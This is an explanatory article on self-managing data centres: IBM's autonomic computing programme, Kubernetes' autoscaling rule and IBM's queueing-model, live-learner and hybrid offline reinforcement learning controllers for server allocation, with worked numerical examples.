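# Autonomic computing and hybrid reinforcement learning for resource allocation in data centres

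## Self-managing computer systems and the allocation problem

Autonomic computing is the effort to build computer systems that configure, repair, tune and protect themselves, so that people need only set the goals. IBM launched it in 2001. It covers everything from installing software to fending off attacks, but a recurring practical problem has been how to allocate servers, processor time, electricity and cooling in data centres, the buildings full of computers that run online services such as banking, shopping and search.

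Rule-based controllers, programs that allocate resources by fixed rules or thresholds written by people, do much of that work. From 2004, IBM's researchers built learned controllers, whose decisions come from training on data, using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and scoring the results. Many later systems are hybrid designs, which combine a learned part with a rule or an explicit model.

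### IBM's case for self-management

Paul Horn, then head of research at IBM, introduced autonomic computing in a speech at Harvard in March 2001 and set out the full argument for it that October in the IBM manifesto *Autonomic Computing*. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort.

Horn's complaint was complexity. Some operating environments had passed 30 million lines of code, written by more than 4,000 programmers, and the internet was connecting them to one another. Horn pointed to hundreds of thousands of unfilled computing jobs in the United States and to estimates that a billion people online might need 200 million technicians to support them. There was a precedent in the telephone industry, where AT&T had met rising demand from the 1920s by automating its switchboards instead of hiring ever more operators.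 The staffing forecasts deserve some caution because the manifesto also promoted rented computing and a programme to build self-management into IBM's own servers. The technical complaint did not depend on those forecasts, since a single server could have hundreds of possible configurations and nobody could readjust thousands of machines by hand within minutes.

In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess turned the manifesto into a research programme and divided self-management into four aims.

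| Aim | Practice in 2003 | With autonomic computing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-configuration | Staff install and connect components by hand, slowly and with errors | Components set themselves up from high-level policies, and the rest of the system adjusts |
| Self-optimisation | Staff set hundreds of tuning parameters by hand | Components keep looking for ways to improve performance and efficiency |
| Self-healing | Programmers can take weeks to find the cause of a fault | The system detects, diagnoses and repairs local faults |
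| Self-protection | Staff detect attacks and cascading failures and recover from them by hand | The system defends itself and uses early warnings to head off wider failures |

Resource allocation belongs mostly under self-optimisation, though it shades into self-healing whenever a server fails and its work has to go elsewhere.

Kephart and Chess also proposed a structure for autonomic systems, in which each part pairs a managed element, such as a server, a database or a whole application, with an autonomic manager that controls it. The manager runs a loop in which it monitors the element and its surroundings, analyses the measurements, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at each step.

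They expected people to come to trust such managers in stages. The software would first collect information for human administrators, then suggest actions, and only later carry out low-level decisions without asking. They worried that automation would reduce the number of human errors but greatly magnify the consequences of any error in specifying a goal. Such an error would also be hard to trace, because a goal shapes the system's behaviour only indirectly. They suggested trying new components in the live system beside older, trusted ones that do the same job, because they thought no test system could match the size and workload of a real one. Learning was also a risk, because the theory of learning programs mostly assumed a stable environment, and in a data centre full of adaptive managers each one would be changing the environment of the others. Kephart had already studied unstable cases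 of this kind with Gerald Tesauro, the IBM researcher who later applied reinforcement learning to server allocation.

### Spare servers and service targets

Demand for an online service changes by the minute. Keeping enough servers for the busiest moment means paying for idle machines the rest of the day, but with too few servers, requests queue and response times may rise abruptly. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, notes that many services have a "performance cliff" beyond a certain load. The allocation problem is to keep a service below that load without paying for much more capacity than it needs, even as the load it can handle changes.

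A service-level objective (SLO) is an operator's target value for some measurement of a service, such as 99% of requests finishing in under 100 milliseconds. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract with consequences for meeting or missing such targets, often a rebate or a penalty. Google distinguishes the two by asking what happens when the service misses its objective; if there is no explicit consequence, there is no SLA. Google Search has internal SLOs but no SLA with the public. *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomic Resource Allocation* (Tesauro, Jong and colleagues, 2006) describes IBM experiments in which the SLA was a curve based on average response time. In each interval, each of two simulated trading sites gained up to 50 points when that time was short and lost up to 150 when it was long.

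The choice of measurement matters as much as the target. Google describes a service that answers a typical request in about 50 milliseconds but takes 20 times as long for 5% of requests. Its average is roughly 97 milliseconds, so it would meet an objective of "under 100 milliseconds on average" even though 5% of requests took a full second. The slow requests would not prompt a controller with that objective to add a server. Google's engineers therefore prefer percentiles. They also advise against requiring a service to meet its objective all the time, and allow an "error budget", a rate of misses that the operator accepts in advance.

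### The Kubernetes rule

The standard example of a rule-based controller comes from Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of servers and which Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, describe as the most widely deployed of its kind. Kubernetes runs a service as a number of identical copies, and its Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA) changes that number. By default it acts every 15 seconds, according to the official documentation, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*. It averages some measurement over all the copies, usually processor use as a share of what each copy has reserved, and applies one formula:

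new copies = current copies × measured use ÷ target use, rounded up

With four copies at 75% use and a target of 50%, the formula gives 4 × 75 ÷ 50 = 6. Four copies at 75% do the work of three fully busy ones, and six copies can do the same work at 50% each. This holds if the load divides evenly and each request takes the same amount of computation however many copies there are.

This rule alone would make the number of copies oscillate. If demand hovered around the level that keeps four copies at exactly 50%, a rise to 52% would give 4.16, which rounds up to five, and a dip to 49% would give 3.92, which rounds up to four. The service would add or remove a copy each time demand crossed that level, and because a new copy takes time to start, some would be removed before doing much work. Two settings reduce this problem. The first is a tolerance band, which stops the HPA from acting while measured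 use is within 10% of the target, here between 45% and 55%. The second is a wait before scaling down, during which the HPA applies the highest result the formula has given in the past five minutes. If a spike pushes the service to six copies and then passes, all six stay up until five minutes after the formula last gave six. The operator pays for two spare copies in the meantime but has them ready if the spike returns. Scaling up has no such wait by default.

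These numbers are compromises. In a deployment with hundreds of copies, a 10% band amounts to tens of them. Kubernetes (2025) announced a way to set the band separately for each service and each direction, and suggested a narrow band for scaling up and a wider one for scaling down. Horn's manifesto had already discussed, in general terms, how often a self-managing system should act, how much delay it can accept between an action and its effect, and how both affect stability. The HPA also closely matches the loop of Kephart and Chess. It monitors processor use, analyses it as a ratio, plans by formula and executes by changing the number of copies. Its knowledge consists of a target and five minutes of past results.

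The HPA has no forecast of demand and no record of what happened the last time it added a copy. People compensate by setting the target low enough to leave spare capacity while new copies start. At a target of 50%, demand can double before the existing copies run out of processor time, while at 70% it can rise by about 43%. Somebody has to choose the target for each service, and a low target means paying for spare capacity all day. Learned autoscalers such as *VERA* (2026), which adjusts the memory of scientific computing jobs, have been proposed because the HPA's rule depends on hand-set thresholds and reacts only once use has already risen.

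### The same decision as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning treats allocation as a series of decisions in which each affects the next. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) formulated the HPA's task this way for a simulated service in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*

The **state** is what the controller observes at a given moment, here processor use, memory use, request rate, the time within which 95% of requests finish, the error rate and the current number of copies. The **action** is the controller's choice to remove two copies, remove one, do nothing, add one or add two. The **reward** is a score for each step. Zhang and colleagues subtracted 0.01 for every running copy and a further 1 whenever the service missed its SLO, so six copies score −0.06 in a good step and −1.06 in a bad one. One missed target therefore counts as much as running a hundred copies for one step.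 A person chose that weighting, and a learner will optimise for it whether or not it matches what the operator wants, which is the danger Kephart and Chess saw in goal-setting.

A **policy** is a mapping from states to actions. The HPA formula is a policy too, one that people wrote down. In reinforcement learning the program works out the mapping for itself, and what it tries to maximise is the sum of rewards over time. A **discount factor**, usually written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward *k* steps away counts γ^*k* times its face value. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every 15 seconds, a reward five minutes off keeps about 82% of its weight and one an hour off about 9%. The **value function**, written Q(*s*, *a*), estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s* and keeping to the policy afterwards:

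Q(*s*, *a*) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Given accurate values, choosing well is easy: take the action with the highest Q.

Suppose four copies of a service can handle current demand, but demand is rising, a new copy takes two steps to start, and the service will miss its SLO in the third step unless copies are added. Holding at four copies gives a better immediate reward (−0.04) than going to six (−0.06). Over all three steps, with γ = 0.99, holding scores about −1.10 and going to six about −0.18. A learner that counts later rewards therefore adds copies before they are needed, which the HPA cannot do because its formula does not account for the future.

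A learner starts with arbitrary estimates of the values and corrects them after each step using the reward it receives. IBM used a version of this correction called Sarsa. To find out what an action does in a given state, the learner must try it at some point, even if the action looks inferior on current estimates. This is called **exploration**. A learner trains **online** when it explores and corrects its estimates while controlling the live system, and **offline** when it learns from recorded data without controlling the system.

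### What learning offered, and what it put at risk

Tesauro and colleagues gave two reasons why reinforcement learning suited autonomic computing. First, it needs no explicit model of the system or its traffic. The usual alternative was a queueing model, a formula that predicts response time from the request rate and the number and speed of the servers. Building a good one takes expert labour and sometimes original research, and doing so for every application conflicted with the programme's aim to remove the need for human management. Second, reinforcement learning accounts for delayed effects, such as those in the minutes after a server moves from one application to another, whereas standard queueing theory describes a system that has reached a steady state.

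The practical benefit of learning depends on the rule it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues simulated six learning algorithms and the HPA formula, set to a sensible 70% target, on six traffic patterns. On every pattern, the formula cost less than any learned controller that kept its missed targets within reason. On some patterns, learned controllers missed fewer targets but cost more. With sudden random spikes, the formula missed its target 30 times on average, while the widely used PPO algorithm missed about 14 times and cost 24% more. When demand drifted up and down at random, the formula missed about 11 times, while SAC missed about twice and cost roughly 28% more. Another algorithm, DDPG, learned to run a single copy whatever the demand, so it cost the least but missed its targets hundreds of times. The researchers attribute this to using an algorithm built for continuous quantities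 to choose a whole number of copies, and suggest too little training as a possible further cause. Some counts of missed targets exceed the 240 decisions in a run, so they are better for ranking the controllers than as exact totals.

A policy like DDPG's does no harm in a simulator, but a working data centre has customers. Tesauro and colleagues gave two reasons why live training there might perform unacceptably. The first estimates are arbitrary, so the starting policy may be arbitrarily bad, and exploration means taking some actions at random. If the learner tries removing two of the four copies running at 75% in the earlier example, the remaining two receive 50% more work than they can handle. In one 15-second step, they build up a backlog that the original four would need another 15 seconds to clear, even if the missing two could return instantly.

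The initial period of poor decisions is also long. The simplest learner keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. Six measurements with ten levels each and five actions make five million entries, and at one decision every 15 seconds, visiting each entry once would take more than two years. Neural networks shorten this by applying what they learn in one state to similar ones, but with weaker guarantees that the estimates will settle. Offline training spares customers this period entirely, but the records contain only the actions that the previous controller took. IBM's researchers first tried live training, in a prototype data centre so simple that random allocations did very little harm.

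## IBM's prototype data centre: a queueing model against a live learner

IBM's researchers named the prototype Unity and ran it on a cluster of identical Linux servers. *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems* (Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, 2004) describes two applications sharing three servers. The 2005 experiments used five servers, and by 2006 Tesauro and colleagues were running three applications on eight.

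Two of the three applications were copies of Trade3, an IBM test program that simulates an online trading site where customers look up share prices, place orders and check their portfolios. The third was a batch job, a long calculation with no customers waiting, which could pause on one server and resume on another. A traffic generator simulated the customers by sending page requests at random moments, with an average rate that varied according to a statistical model of the bursts and lulls in real web traffic. Each server ran one application at a time, and every five seconds the system decided again how to allocate the servers. Every server had all the software installed, so moving one to another application took almost no time.

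Unity followed the design of Kephart and Chess, with components that interacted only through fixed interfaces. *A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Autonomic Computing* (Tesauro, Chess and colleagues, 2004) describes how the components found one another through a registry, and how a watchdog program detected when the store of administrators' goals failed, so that Unity could start a replacement. At that stage the arbiter, which divided up the servers, had no such protection.

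### Goals as payment curves

An administrator can state a goal as an action rule, such as "if the workload exceeds 10 requests a second, add a processor", or as a target, such as "average response time under 200 milliseconds" (both examples are from Kephart's 2005 *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges*). Walsh and colleagues objected that whoever writes an action rule must understand the system's inner workings, the burden autonomic computing was meant to remove. A target avoids this problem but only divides performance into acceptable and unacceptable, so it gives a controller no reason to improve an acceptable result and does not rank two unacceptable ones.

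Unity used utility functions instead. A utility function assigns a number, usually an amount of money, to every state the system might be in. For Trade3 in 2005 the number depended on the average response time *T*, in milliseconds, over five seconds:

payment = 200 ÷ (1 + e^((*T* − 40)/5)) − 100

The payment is about 96 for a response time of 20 milliseconds, zero for 40 and about −76 for 50, and it always stays between −100 and 100. The batch job had no response time, so its payment depended only on its number of servers. It was −20 for none, then 8, 34, 58, 80 and 100 for one to five. Because both payments are in the same unit, a program can work out whether a faster website is worth a slower calculation. People still have to choose the numbers, and Walsh and colleagues expected them often to struggle to express what the parts of a large system were worth to them.

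### The application managers and the arbiter

Each application had its own manager, a program that measured demand and performance and worked out what the application would be worth with one server, with two, and so on. The manager sent only this list of values to the arbiter, which chose the division of servers with the highest total value.

The table below uses invented values for five servers. Each trading site must have at least one.

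| Value with this many servers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | – | −100 | 20 | 45 | 48 |
| Site B | – | 30 | 45 | 48 | 49 |
| Batch job | −70 | −20 | 15 | 40 | – |
| Site A after a rise in demand | – | −140 | −100 | 20 | 45 |

At first, the best division gives two servers to site A, one to site B and two to the batch job, for a total of 20 + 30 + 15 = 65. Moving a server from the batch job to site A would add 25 to site A's value but take 35 from the batch job's. After demand rises, a third server would add 120 to site A's value, so the arbiter moves one there from the batch job, for a total of 20 + 30 − 20 = 30. The arbiter needs no information about why site A's values changed. The HPA sizes each service separately, and its formula doesn't include what other services would lose.

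The arbiter itself needs little computation. It can find the best split of every possible number of servers between two applications, then add the third application to that result, and so on. The work grows with the number of applications times the square of the number of servers, so ten applications on a hundred servers need on the order of 100,000 steps. Researchers can also add or replace an application without changing the arbiter. Das, Kephart and colleagues (2006) built this part of Unity into two commercial IBM packages, one that ran business applications and one that assigned servers to them. According to Kephart (2011), in *The Utility of Utility*, the change had to come in stages because the two products' release cycles did not coincide.

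In an early run in 2004, a fast trading site was worth up to 1,000 and a slow one nothing, with the drop centred on a response time of 30 milliseconds. The batch job was worth 200, 300 or 350 with one, two or three servers. When demand peaked, even three servers could not make the site fast enough to earn anything. The arbiter therefore maximised the total value by giving all three to the batch job, which left the site's customers with none. Later in the run the researchers moved the drop to 40 milliseconds, and at the next peak three servers were enough for the site to have a positive value. Changing the goal had altered the system's behaviour without any change to its programs. By 2005 the researchers had also added a rule that a trading site always keeps at least one server, even if that lowers the total value.

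### Predicting response time with a queueing model

The hard part of a manager's job is working out the value of allocations that its application does not currently have. In 2004 the researchers measured these values in advance by running Trade3 at several levels of demand on one, two and three servers, for 15 minutes at each point, and interpolating linearly between the points. Walsh and colleagues judged that this would be infeasible for more complex systems. By 2005 Rajarshi Das, another IBM researcher, had replaced the measurements with a queueing model.

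Suppose requests reach one server at random moments at an average rate of λ per second, the server can handle μ per second, and each request spends an average time *T* there, counting both waiting and service. At any moment about λ*T* requests are present, because λ arrive each second and each stays for *T* seconds. A new request must wait for all of these and then for its own service, each taking 1/μ seconds on average. So

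*T* = (λ*T* + 1)/μ, which rearranges to *T* = 1/(μ − λ)

The argument assumes that service times follow an exponential distribution, in which a half-finished request has on average as long still to run as a new one. With *n* servers taking requests in turn, each receives λ/*n* per second, and the estimate becomes

response time = 1/(μ − λ/*n*)

Tesauro and colleagues found that Trade3's service times under moderate load were close to exponential, with a mean of 8.3 milliseconds, so μ is about 120 requests per second. The table applies the formula to a demand of 200 requests per second and adds the 2005 payments for a five-server system.

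| Servers for the site | Requests per second on each | Estimated response time | Site's payment | Batch job's payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Grows without limit | −100 | 80 | −20 |
| 2 | 100 | 49 ms | −71 | 58 | −13 |
| 3 | 67 | 19 ms | 97 | 34 | 131 |
| 4 | 50 | 14 ms | 99 | 8 | 107 |
| 5 | 40 | 12 ms | 99 | −20 | 79 |

Adding a third server cuts the response time by 30 milliseconds, but adding a fourth cuts it by only about 4 more. With two servers, each is 83% busy, and a queue lengthens sharply as a server nears its limit. The same arithmetic explains the "performance cliff" in Google's account of service levels.

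The manager did not treat μ as a constant, because servers slow down and the mix of requests changes. Every five seconds it ran the formula backwards, using the measured response time and the current number of servers:

μ = 1/(measured response time) + λ/*n*

It then predicted the response time for each possible allocation in the next interval, assuming that demand would stay the same, which is reasonable when demand changes only slightly from one step to the next.

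The weak point of this method is that one unusual interval can distort the estimate. Trade3 ran on Java, which pauses from time to time to reclaim unused memory, and the researchers attributed the slowest 0.2–0.3% of requests to these pauses. Suppose a pause raises the average response time to 40 milliseconds in one interval, with 200 requests per second and three servers. Solving the formula for μ gives 25 + 67 = 92, as if every server had lost a quarter of its speed. With that estimate, the predicted response time is again 40 milliseconds with three servers, which earns nothing, and 24 milliseconds with four, which earns about 92. The arbiter would therefore take a server from the batch job, although the slowdown had already passed.

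Das, Tesauro and Walsh (2005), in *Model-Based and Model-Free Approaches to Autonomic Resource Allocation*, therefore averaged each new estimate of μ equally with the previous smoothed one. In the example, the smoothed estimate is about 106. Three servers then have a predicted response time of 25 milliseconds and a payment of about 90. A fourth would add only 8 while costing the batch job 26, so the arbiter does not move any servers. Smoothing also delays the reaction when servers really do slow down, since half the error remains after one interval and a quarter after two.

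With smoothing, the predicted average response time was within 20% of the actual time under steady load, across a wide range of demand and server numbers. Das and colleagues note that practitioners often consider this accuracy more than adequate.

### The live learner of 2005

Tesauro (2005), in *Online Resource Allocation Using Decompositional Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the formula with a table. It had a row for each level of demand, from 0 to 325 page requests per second in steps of 2.5, and a column for each number of servers from one to five, for a total of 650 cells. Each cell held an estimate of the value function for that demand and number of servers. When the arbiter needed values, the manager read out the five numbers in the row for current demand.

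Every 2.5 seconds the learner corrected one cell using the Sarsa(0) rule. Sarsa stands for the state, action, reward, next state and next action that the rule uses. The zero means that it looks only one step ahead.

new *Q* = old *Q* + α × (reward + γ × next *Q* − old *Q*)

The learning rate α sets how much a cell's value changes in one correction. It started at 0.2 and fell as the cell accumulated visits, reaching 0.1 after 80 visits. The discount factor γ was 0.5, so a payment ten seconds away counted for a sixteenth of its value.

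Suppose demand is 200, the site has three servers, and the cell for that combination holds 120. Requests take 19 milliseconds, which earns a reward of 97. At the next step demand is 205, the site still has three servers, and the corresponding cell holds 118. The reward plus the discounted next value is 97 + 0.5 × 118 = 156, which is 36 more than the old estimate. With α at 0.2, the first cell rises by about 7, to 127. The correction brings the estimate closer to what has just happened, without using any information about queues or server speeds.

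Rather than begin with arbitrary estimates, Tesauro filled the table in advance with a guess that value falls in a straight line as demand per server rises:

starting *Q* = 200 − 1.2 × (demand ÷ servers)

The ceiling of 200 is the value of receiving the top payment of 100 at every step forever, with each payment counted at half the weight of the one before (100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200). The 120 and 118 in the example also come from the guess. The guess is crude, because the real values stay almost flat and then fall steeply near overload, but it ranks allocations in a sensible order.

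The arbiter explored by making a random allocation 10% of the time, but the system still visited some cells far more than others. Tesauro assumed that extra servers should never lower the value and that extra demand should never raise it. When an update violated either assumption, the program partly corrected the values, changing the less-visited cell more. Both constraints made learning markedly faster and more accurate.

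Training took about a night. Kephart's 2005 talk reported a run from a random starting table that took 16 hours and about 25,000 updates. Tesauro checked in two ways whether the table had settled. In one test, he reset the visit counts, which returned the learning rates to their highest values, and trained for another night. The table's values changed little. In the other, he started from random numbers and got mostly the same table after the same 60,000 updates. The differences were mainly in cells that the arbiter seldom visited, for which both runs had little data.

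### Why each application learned alone

The textbook choice would have been a single learner inside the arbiter that observed every application's demand, chose the whole allocation and received the total payment. If the future depends only on the current state and action, such a table learner's estimates are proven to settle on correct values, provided that it tries every action often enough and its learning rate shrinks suitably. But the size of the table multiplies with each application. For two trading sites, Tesauro calculated about 211,000 cells, against 650 for each separate learner, and a night's training would have left most of the larger table unvisited.

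Tesauro therefore gave each trading site its own learner, which observed only that site's demand, servers and payments. The learner's table stays the same size however many other applications share the data centre. Using separate learners also explains the choice of Sarsa over the better-known Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the value of a state by assuming that the best action comes next. For a single site that usually means more servers, but the arbiter often gives them to another application. Sarsa uses the allocation that the site actually received.

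Using separate learners meant losing the guarantee, because the arbiter's decisions depend on things that a single application cannot observe. Tesauro gave a simple example. Application A has steady random demand, while B is a share-trading platform that needs many servers when the market is open and few when it is closed. A is therefore likely to lose servers every morning. Unless A's state includes the time of day, its table mixes market hours with the rest, and its estimates are worse than they could be. With two learners, each also changes the conditions under which the other learns, a danger Kephart and Chess had foreseen. Tesauro argued that if the learning rates shrink to zero, the tables must eventually stop changing, but they need not stop at the best allocation. Experiments were needed to find out whether the method worked on a given system.

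### How the two compared

In the main experiment, the researchers shared five servers between one trading site and the batch job, and tested four controllers on the same pattern of demand. The first allocated servers at random. The second always gave three servers to the site and two to the batch job, the best fixed division. The third used the smoothed queueing model, and the fourth was the learner, started from the straight-line guess. Each controller's score was its average total payment per decision. The researchers calculated an upper limit of around 150 for any controller with the same information.

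The queueing model and the learner scored almost the same. Both came reasonably close to the limit and did much better than the random and fixed divisions. Das and colleagues also compared individual decisions and found that the two usually chose the same allocation at a given level of demand. When they differed, the queueing model tended to give the site slightly more servers, while the learner accepted a little more risk to the site to help the batch job.

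A second experiment added another trading site with its own independent demand, and so a second learner. The learners scored about 1% higher than the queueing models. Tesauro described their results as equal to or slightly better than the models', but Das and colleagues wrote that they could not call the 1% difference significant. Adding the second learner did not noticeably lengthen training or worsen the allocations.

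The comparison favoured the queueing model in that the learner's score included its random allocations and all its early mistakes, while the model's score included neither. The learner also used less information, because its table ignored the response times from which the model estimated μ. But the learner's scored run started from a sensible table. A run from a random table eventually reached similar values but made very poor allocations at first. The test could not show a large difference between the methods, as both were already near the upper limit on performance.

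The stronger argument for learning was therefore that it saved labour. The queueing model had taken considerable research effort and a detailed understanding of the prototype. The learner needed less, though its designer still had to choose demand as the one useful measurement, guess the shape of the starting table and know how value should vary with demand and servers.

The two methods are also vulnerable to different changes in the system. If an operator rewrites the payment curve, the queueing model needs no change, because it predicts response times and the manager applies the new curve to them. The learner might need to start again, because its table holds payments. If customers gradually change their behaviour, the model may become less accurate, while the learner might be able to keep up. Das and colleagues raised these as possibilities and did not test them. The falling learning rate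 weakens the case that the learner could keep up, since after 720 visits to a cell, each correction moves its value only a tenth as far as it did at the start.

### What kept the method small

The table was the most obvious limit, since adding one measurement with ten levels, such as queue length, would increase it from 650 cells to 6,500. Extra measurements would also have made it harder to guess a good starting table. Tesauro and colleagues later called representing a site by its demand alone a severe approximation. It was good enough for Trade3, but they had no assurance that it would be for a more complicated application.

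Exploration did little harm in the prototype because a random allocation lasted only five seconds and the arbiter could then reverse it almost instantly. Walsh and colleagues expected an arbiter in a real data centre to act every few minutes, because moving a server means finishing its current work, changing its connections and perhaps installing software. Unity's arbiter made 720 decisions an hour, about 72 of them random. An arbiter acting every five minutes would make 12 an hour, so a learner would take 60 times as long to see as many allocations. The 16 hours of training would become 40 days, and each random allocation would last five minutes instead of five seconds.

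Neither method had yet had to handle delays in transferring servers, which also caused a problem. The queueing formula ignores them, and the learner's table did not record how many servers the site had held a moment earlier, so the learner could not distinguish a working server from one still being transferred. Tesauro still expected reinforcement learning to perform well with such delays.

Das and colleagues proposed replacing the table with a neural network or similar method, and letting a queueing model make the decisions during early training. They thought the model could also limit exploration to allocations close to its own choice, if those performed nearly as well. IBM's next version trained offline on records of the model's decisions, with no random allocations.

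## IBM's hybrid of 2006: learning offline from another controller's decisions

IBM's researchers called the new method hybrid RL. A queueing model allocates the servers as before while the system keeps a log. A small neural network trains on the log and then takes over from the queueing model. Because it trains offline, customers never experience its early mistakes. Tesauro and colleagues tried this on the prototype with its three applications and eight servers. In every comparison, the trained networks earned more than the queueing model whose decisions they had learned from.

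### From a log to a controller

The log records the state (demand, in page requests per second), the action (the number of servers received) and the reward (the payment under the SLA) for each trading site in every five-second interval. It does not record how the old controller reached its decisions, so that controller could be almost anything. *Method and Apparatus for Reward-Based Learning of Improved Systems Management Policies* (Tesauro, Das and colleagues, 2009), a patent application first filed in January 2006, lists hand-written rules and a human administrator among the possibilities.

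Each trading site has its own neural network, which estimates the value function from current demand, the number of servers the site had in the previous interval, and the number it has now. Twelve hidden units each compute a weighted sum of these inputs and pass it through an S-shaped curve, and the output is a weighted sum of the 12 results. If every unit, including the output unit, also has a constant term, the network has 61 adjustable weights. A table with the same three inputs, and demand in steps as fine as in 2005, would need about 7,800 cells.

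Training starts from random weights and goes through the log one record at a time. For each record, the Sarsa rule of 2005 gives a target, which is the payment plus half the network's current estimate for the next record. The program then changes each weight slightly, in proportion to its share in the error, whereas the old learner corrected a single cell. The researchers typically ran 10,000 to 20,000 sweeps, or passes through the whole log.

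The researchers made so many sweeps through the records for two reasons. First, reinforcement learning needs a great deal of data, and the live learner of 2005 had used each observation only once before discarding it. Second, each target contains one of the network's own estimates, so every correction changes the targets for other records. Many small corrections give the estimates and targets time to settle together, though the researchers had no proof that they would. In practice, the total squared error fell fairly steadily until it levelled off, but it was noisy enough that the program had to look back over many sweeps to judge when to stop. Shuffling the records sped up the learning.

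The researchers could also have avoided a bad start by setting the network's initial weights to give a sensible policy and then training it live, as Tesauro had done with the table. They expected this to be hard because it would take expertise in both the particular system and neural networks. They also thought a carefully chosen start might lead to a worse final policy than a random one.

Once training ends, the manager values its options with the network instead of the queueing formula. For each possible new number of servers, it gives the network that number, the current demand and the number of servers the site already has. It sends the resulting list of values to the arbiter, which works as before. In the patent application by Tesauro and colleagues, all the managers switch to their new networks at about the same time.

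The cycle can then repeat. The new networks run the system, their decisions go into a second log, and a second set of networks trains on it. The 2006 experiments stopped after one round.

The network takes the previous allocation as a third input, which lets it distinguish a working server from one still in transfer. The 2005 learner could not do this. A table indexed by demand and servers has a single value for "300 requests per second with four servers", which averages the intervals when the site already had four servers with those when the fourth had just arrived. The previous allocation is enough to separate the two cases as long as the effects of a transfer last no more than one interval. For longer delays, the network would also need earlier allocations.

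### The policy improvement argument

Hybrid RL can outperform the controller whose decisions it learns from because its network learns how much those decisions earned, and the arbiter then looks for the allocation with the highest estimated earnings. A program that simply imitated the controller could outperform it only by luck.

The theoretical support is Richard Bellman's policy improvement theorem, from the 1950s. Call the old controller's policy π. Its value function, Q^π, assumes that π makes every decision after the first. Now define a new policy π′ that always takes the action with the highest Q^π. By definition,

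Q^π(*s*, π′(*s*)) ≥ Q^π(*s*, π(*s*))

So following π′ for one step and then returning to π earns at least as much as following π throughout. Suppose the queueing model would move a server, for a total value of 118, but leaving the server in place and following the model from then on would give 121, a gain of 3. The same reasoning applies in the next state, so following π′ for two steps is at least as good as following it for one, three steps at least as good as two, and so on. Following π′ forever therefore earns at least as much as following π from every starting state. It earns strictly more from at least one state unless π was already optimal.

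Tesauro and colleagues combined this result with proofs that learning rules like Sarsa find the correct value function of a fixed policy, given enough data. Together these results suggest that one can run any acceptable controller, learn its value function, and then get a better policy by choosing the actions with the highest values.

### Conditions that the prototype did not meet

The theorem applies to a single decision-maker that observes the whole state and has exact values for every action. The researchers acknowledged that their applications were not exactly Markovian, that a neural network only approximates the values, and that each site learned separately. They also trained without exploration.

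**Approximate values.** Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true value. The arbiter may then prefer an action that is really worse than the old controller's by up to 2ε, since the estimate could be ε too high for one and ε too low for the other. The mistake can recur at each later step, so in the worst case the new policy falls short of the old one by

2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε ÷ (1 − γ)

The worst case is 4ε with IBM's discount factor of 0.5, but would be 200ε with a factor of 0.99. Rewards more than a few intervals away hardly counted in the prototype, which made the method less sensitive to errors. But a policy trained this way cannot take account of anything more than about half a minute ahead.

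The network's inputs are demand and two server counts. The system they describe is not exactly Markovian, because they don't contain everything in its past that affects its future. For example, an interval that begins with a backlog of unanswered requests will earn less than one that begins with empty queues, even if the inputs are identical. The researchers chose demand as the only measure of load because it had worked in 2005. The patent application describes a version that also uses average response time and queue length, and the researchers planned to test whether such inputs would raise performance or only lengthen training.

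The theorem compares one policy with another for the whole system, but each site's network estimates only that site's payments, under the allocations that the old controllers produced. Those allocations change when all the networks take over together. For example, site A's log may show that it usually kept a fourth server for several intervals after receiving it. If site B's new network values extra servers more highly than B's old model did, A will lose the server sooner, and A's estimate of its worth is too high. The low discount factor helps with this problem too, because it gives little weight to what happens to a server three or four intervals later.

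If the old controller always made the same choice in the same situation, the log would contain nothing about the alternatives. The researchers expected this to cause trouble. But a companion paper, *Improvement of Systems Management Policies Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning* (Tesauro, Jong and colleagues, 2006), reports that the switch to neural networks "surprisingly, eliminated the need for exploratory actions". The researchers attribute this to the network's ability to generalise from the actions in the log to similar ones.

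The layout of the prototype probably helped as well, because each site's allocation depended on the other site's demand. At 200 requests per second, site A might have received two servers at one moment and four at another, so its log contained varied allocations at the same level of demand, although nobody had randomised them. The arbiter's response to things that A cannot observe breaks the Markov condition, but it also supplied the variety that exploration normally provides. A data centre with a single application would lack this variety. The researchers thought that general use of hybrid RL would probably require some exploratory actions at some point, and the patent application allows for them.

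### The same idea in later research

This procedure is now called a one-step method. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines one-step methods as those that first estimate the values of the policy that produced the data and then improve on that policy once. They avoid a major source of error because they never evaluate the new policy using data from the old one.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, trained controllers for simulated robots on fixed sets of records and found that one step of improvement was often better than many. On records from a moderately good hopping robot, one step scored 83.3, while an otherwise similar method that kept alternating between evaluation and improvement scored 54.2. They argue that each further round on the same records favours actions whose values the previous round overestimated,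 so errors accumulate. IBM's proposed cycle is less exposed to this because each round would collect a new log with the new controller in charge.

The exception was data from robots that had moved at random, such as a running robot on which the one-step method scored 6.9 and the repeated method 16.3. Hybrid RL, however, improved greatly on random server allocations. A likely reason is that server allocation has a shorter time horizon. One-step values assume that the old policy makes all later decisions, which is a serious problem when that policy is random and a robot must coordinate a long series of movements. A server allocation brings its benefit within seconds, so what a random controller would do afterwards matters less.

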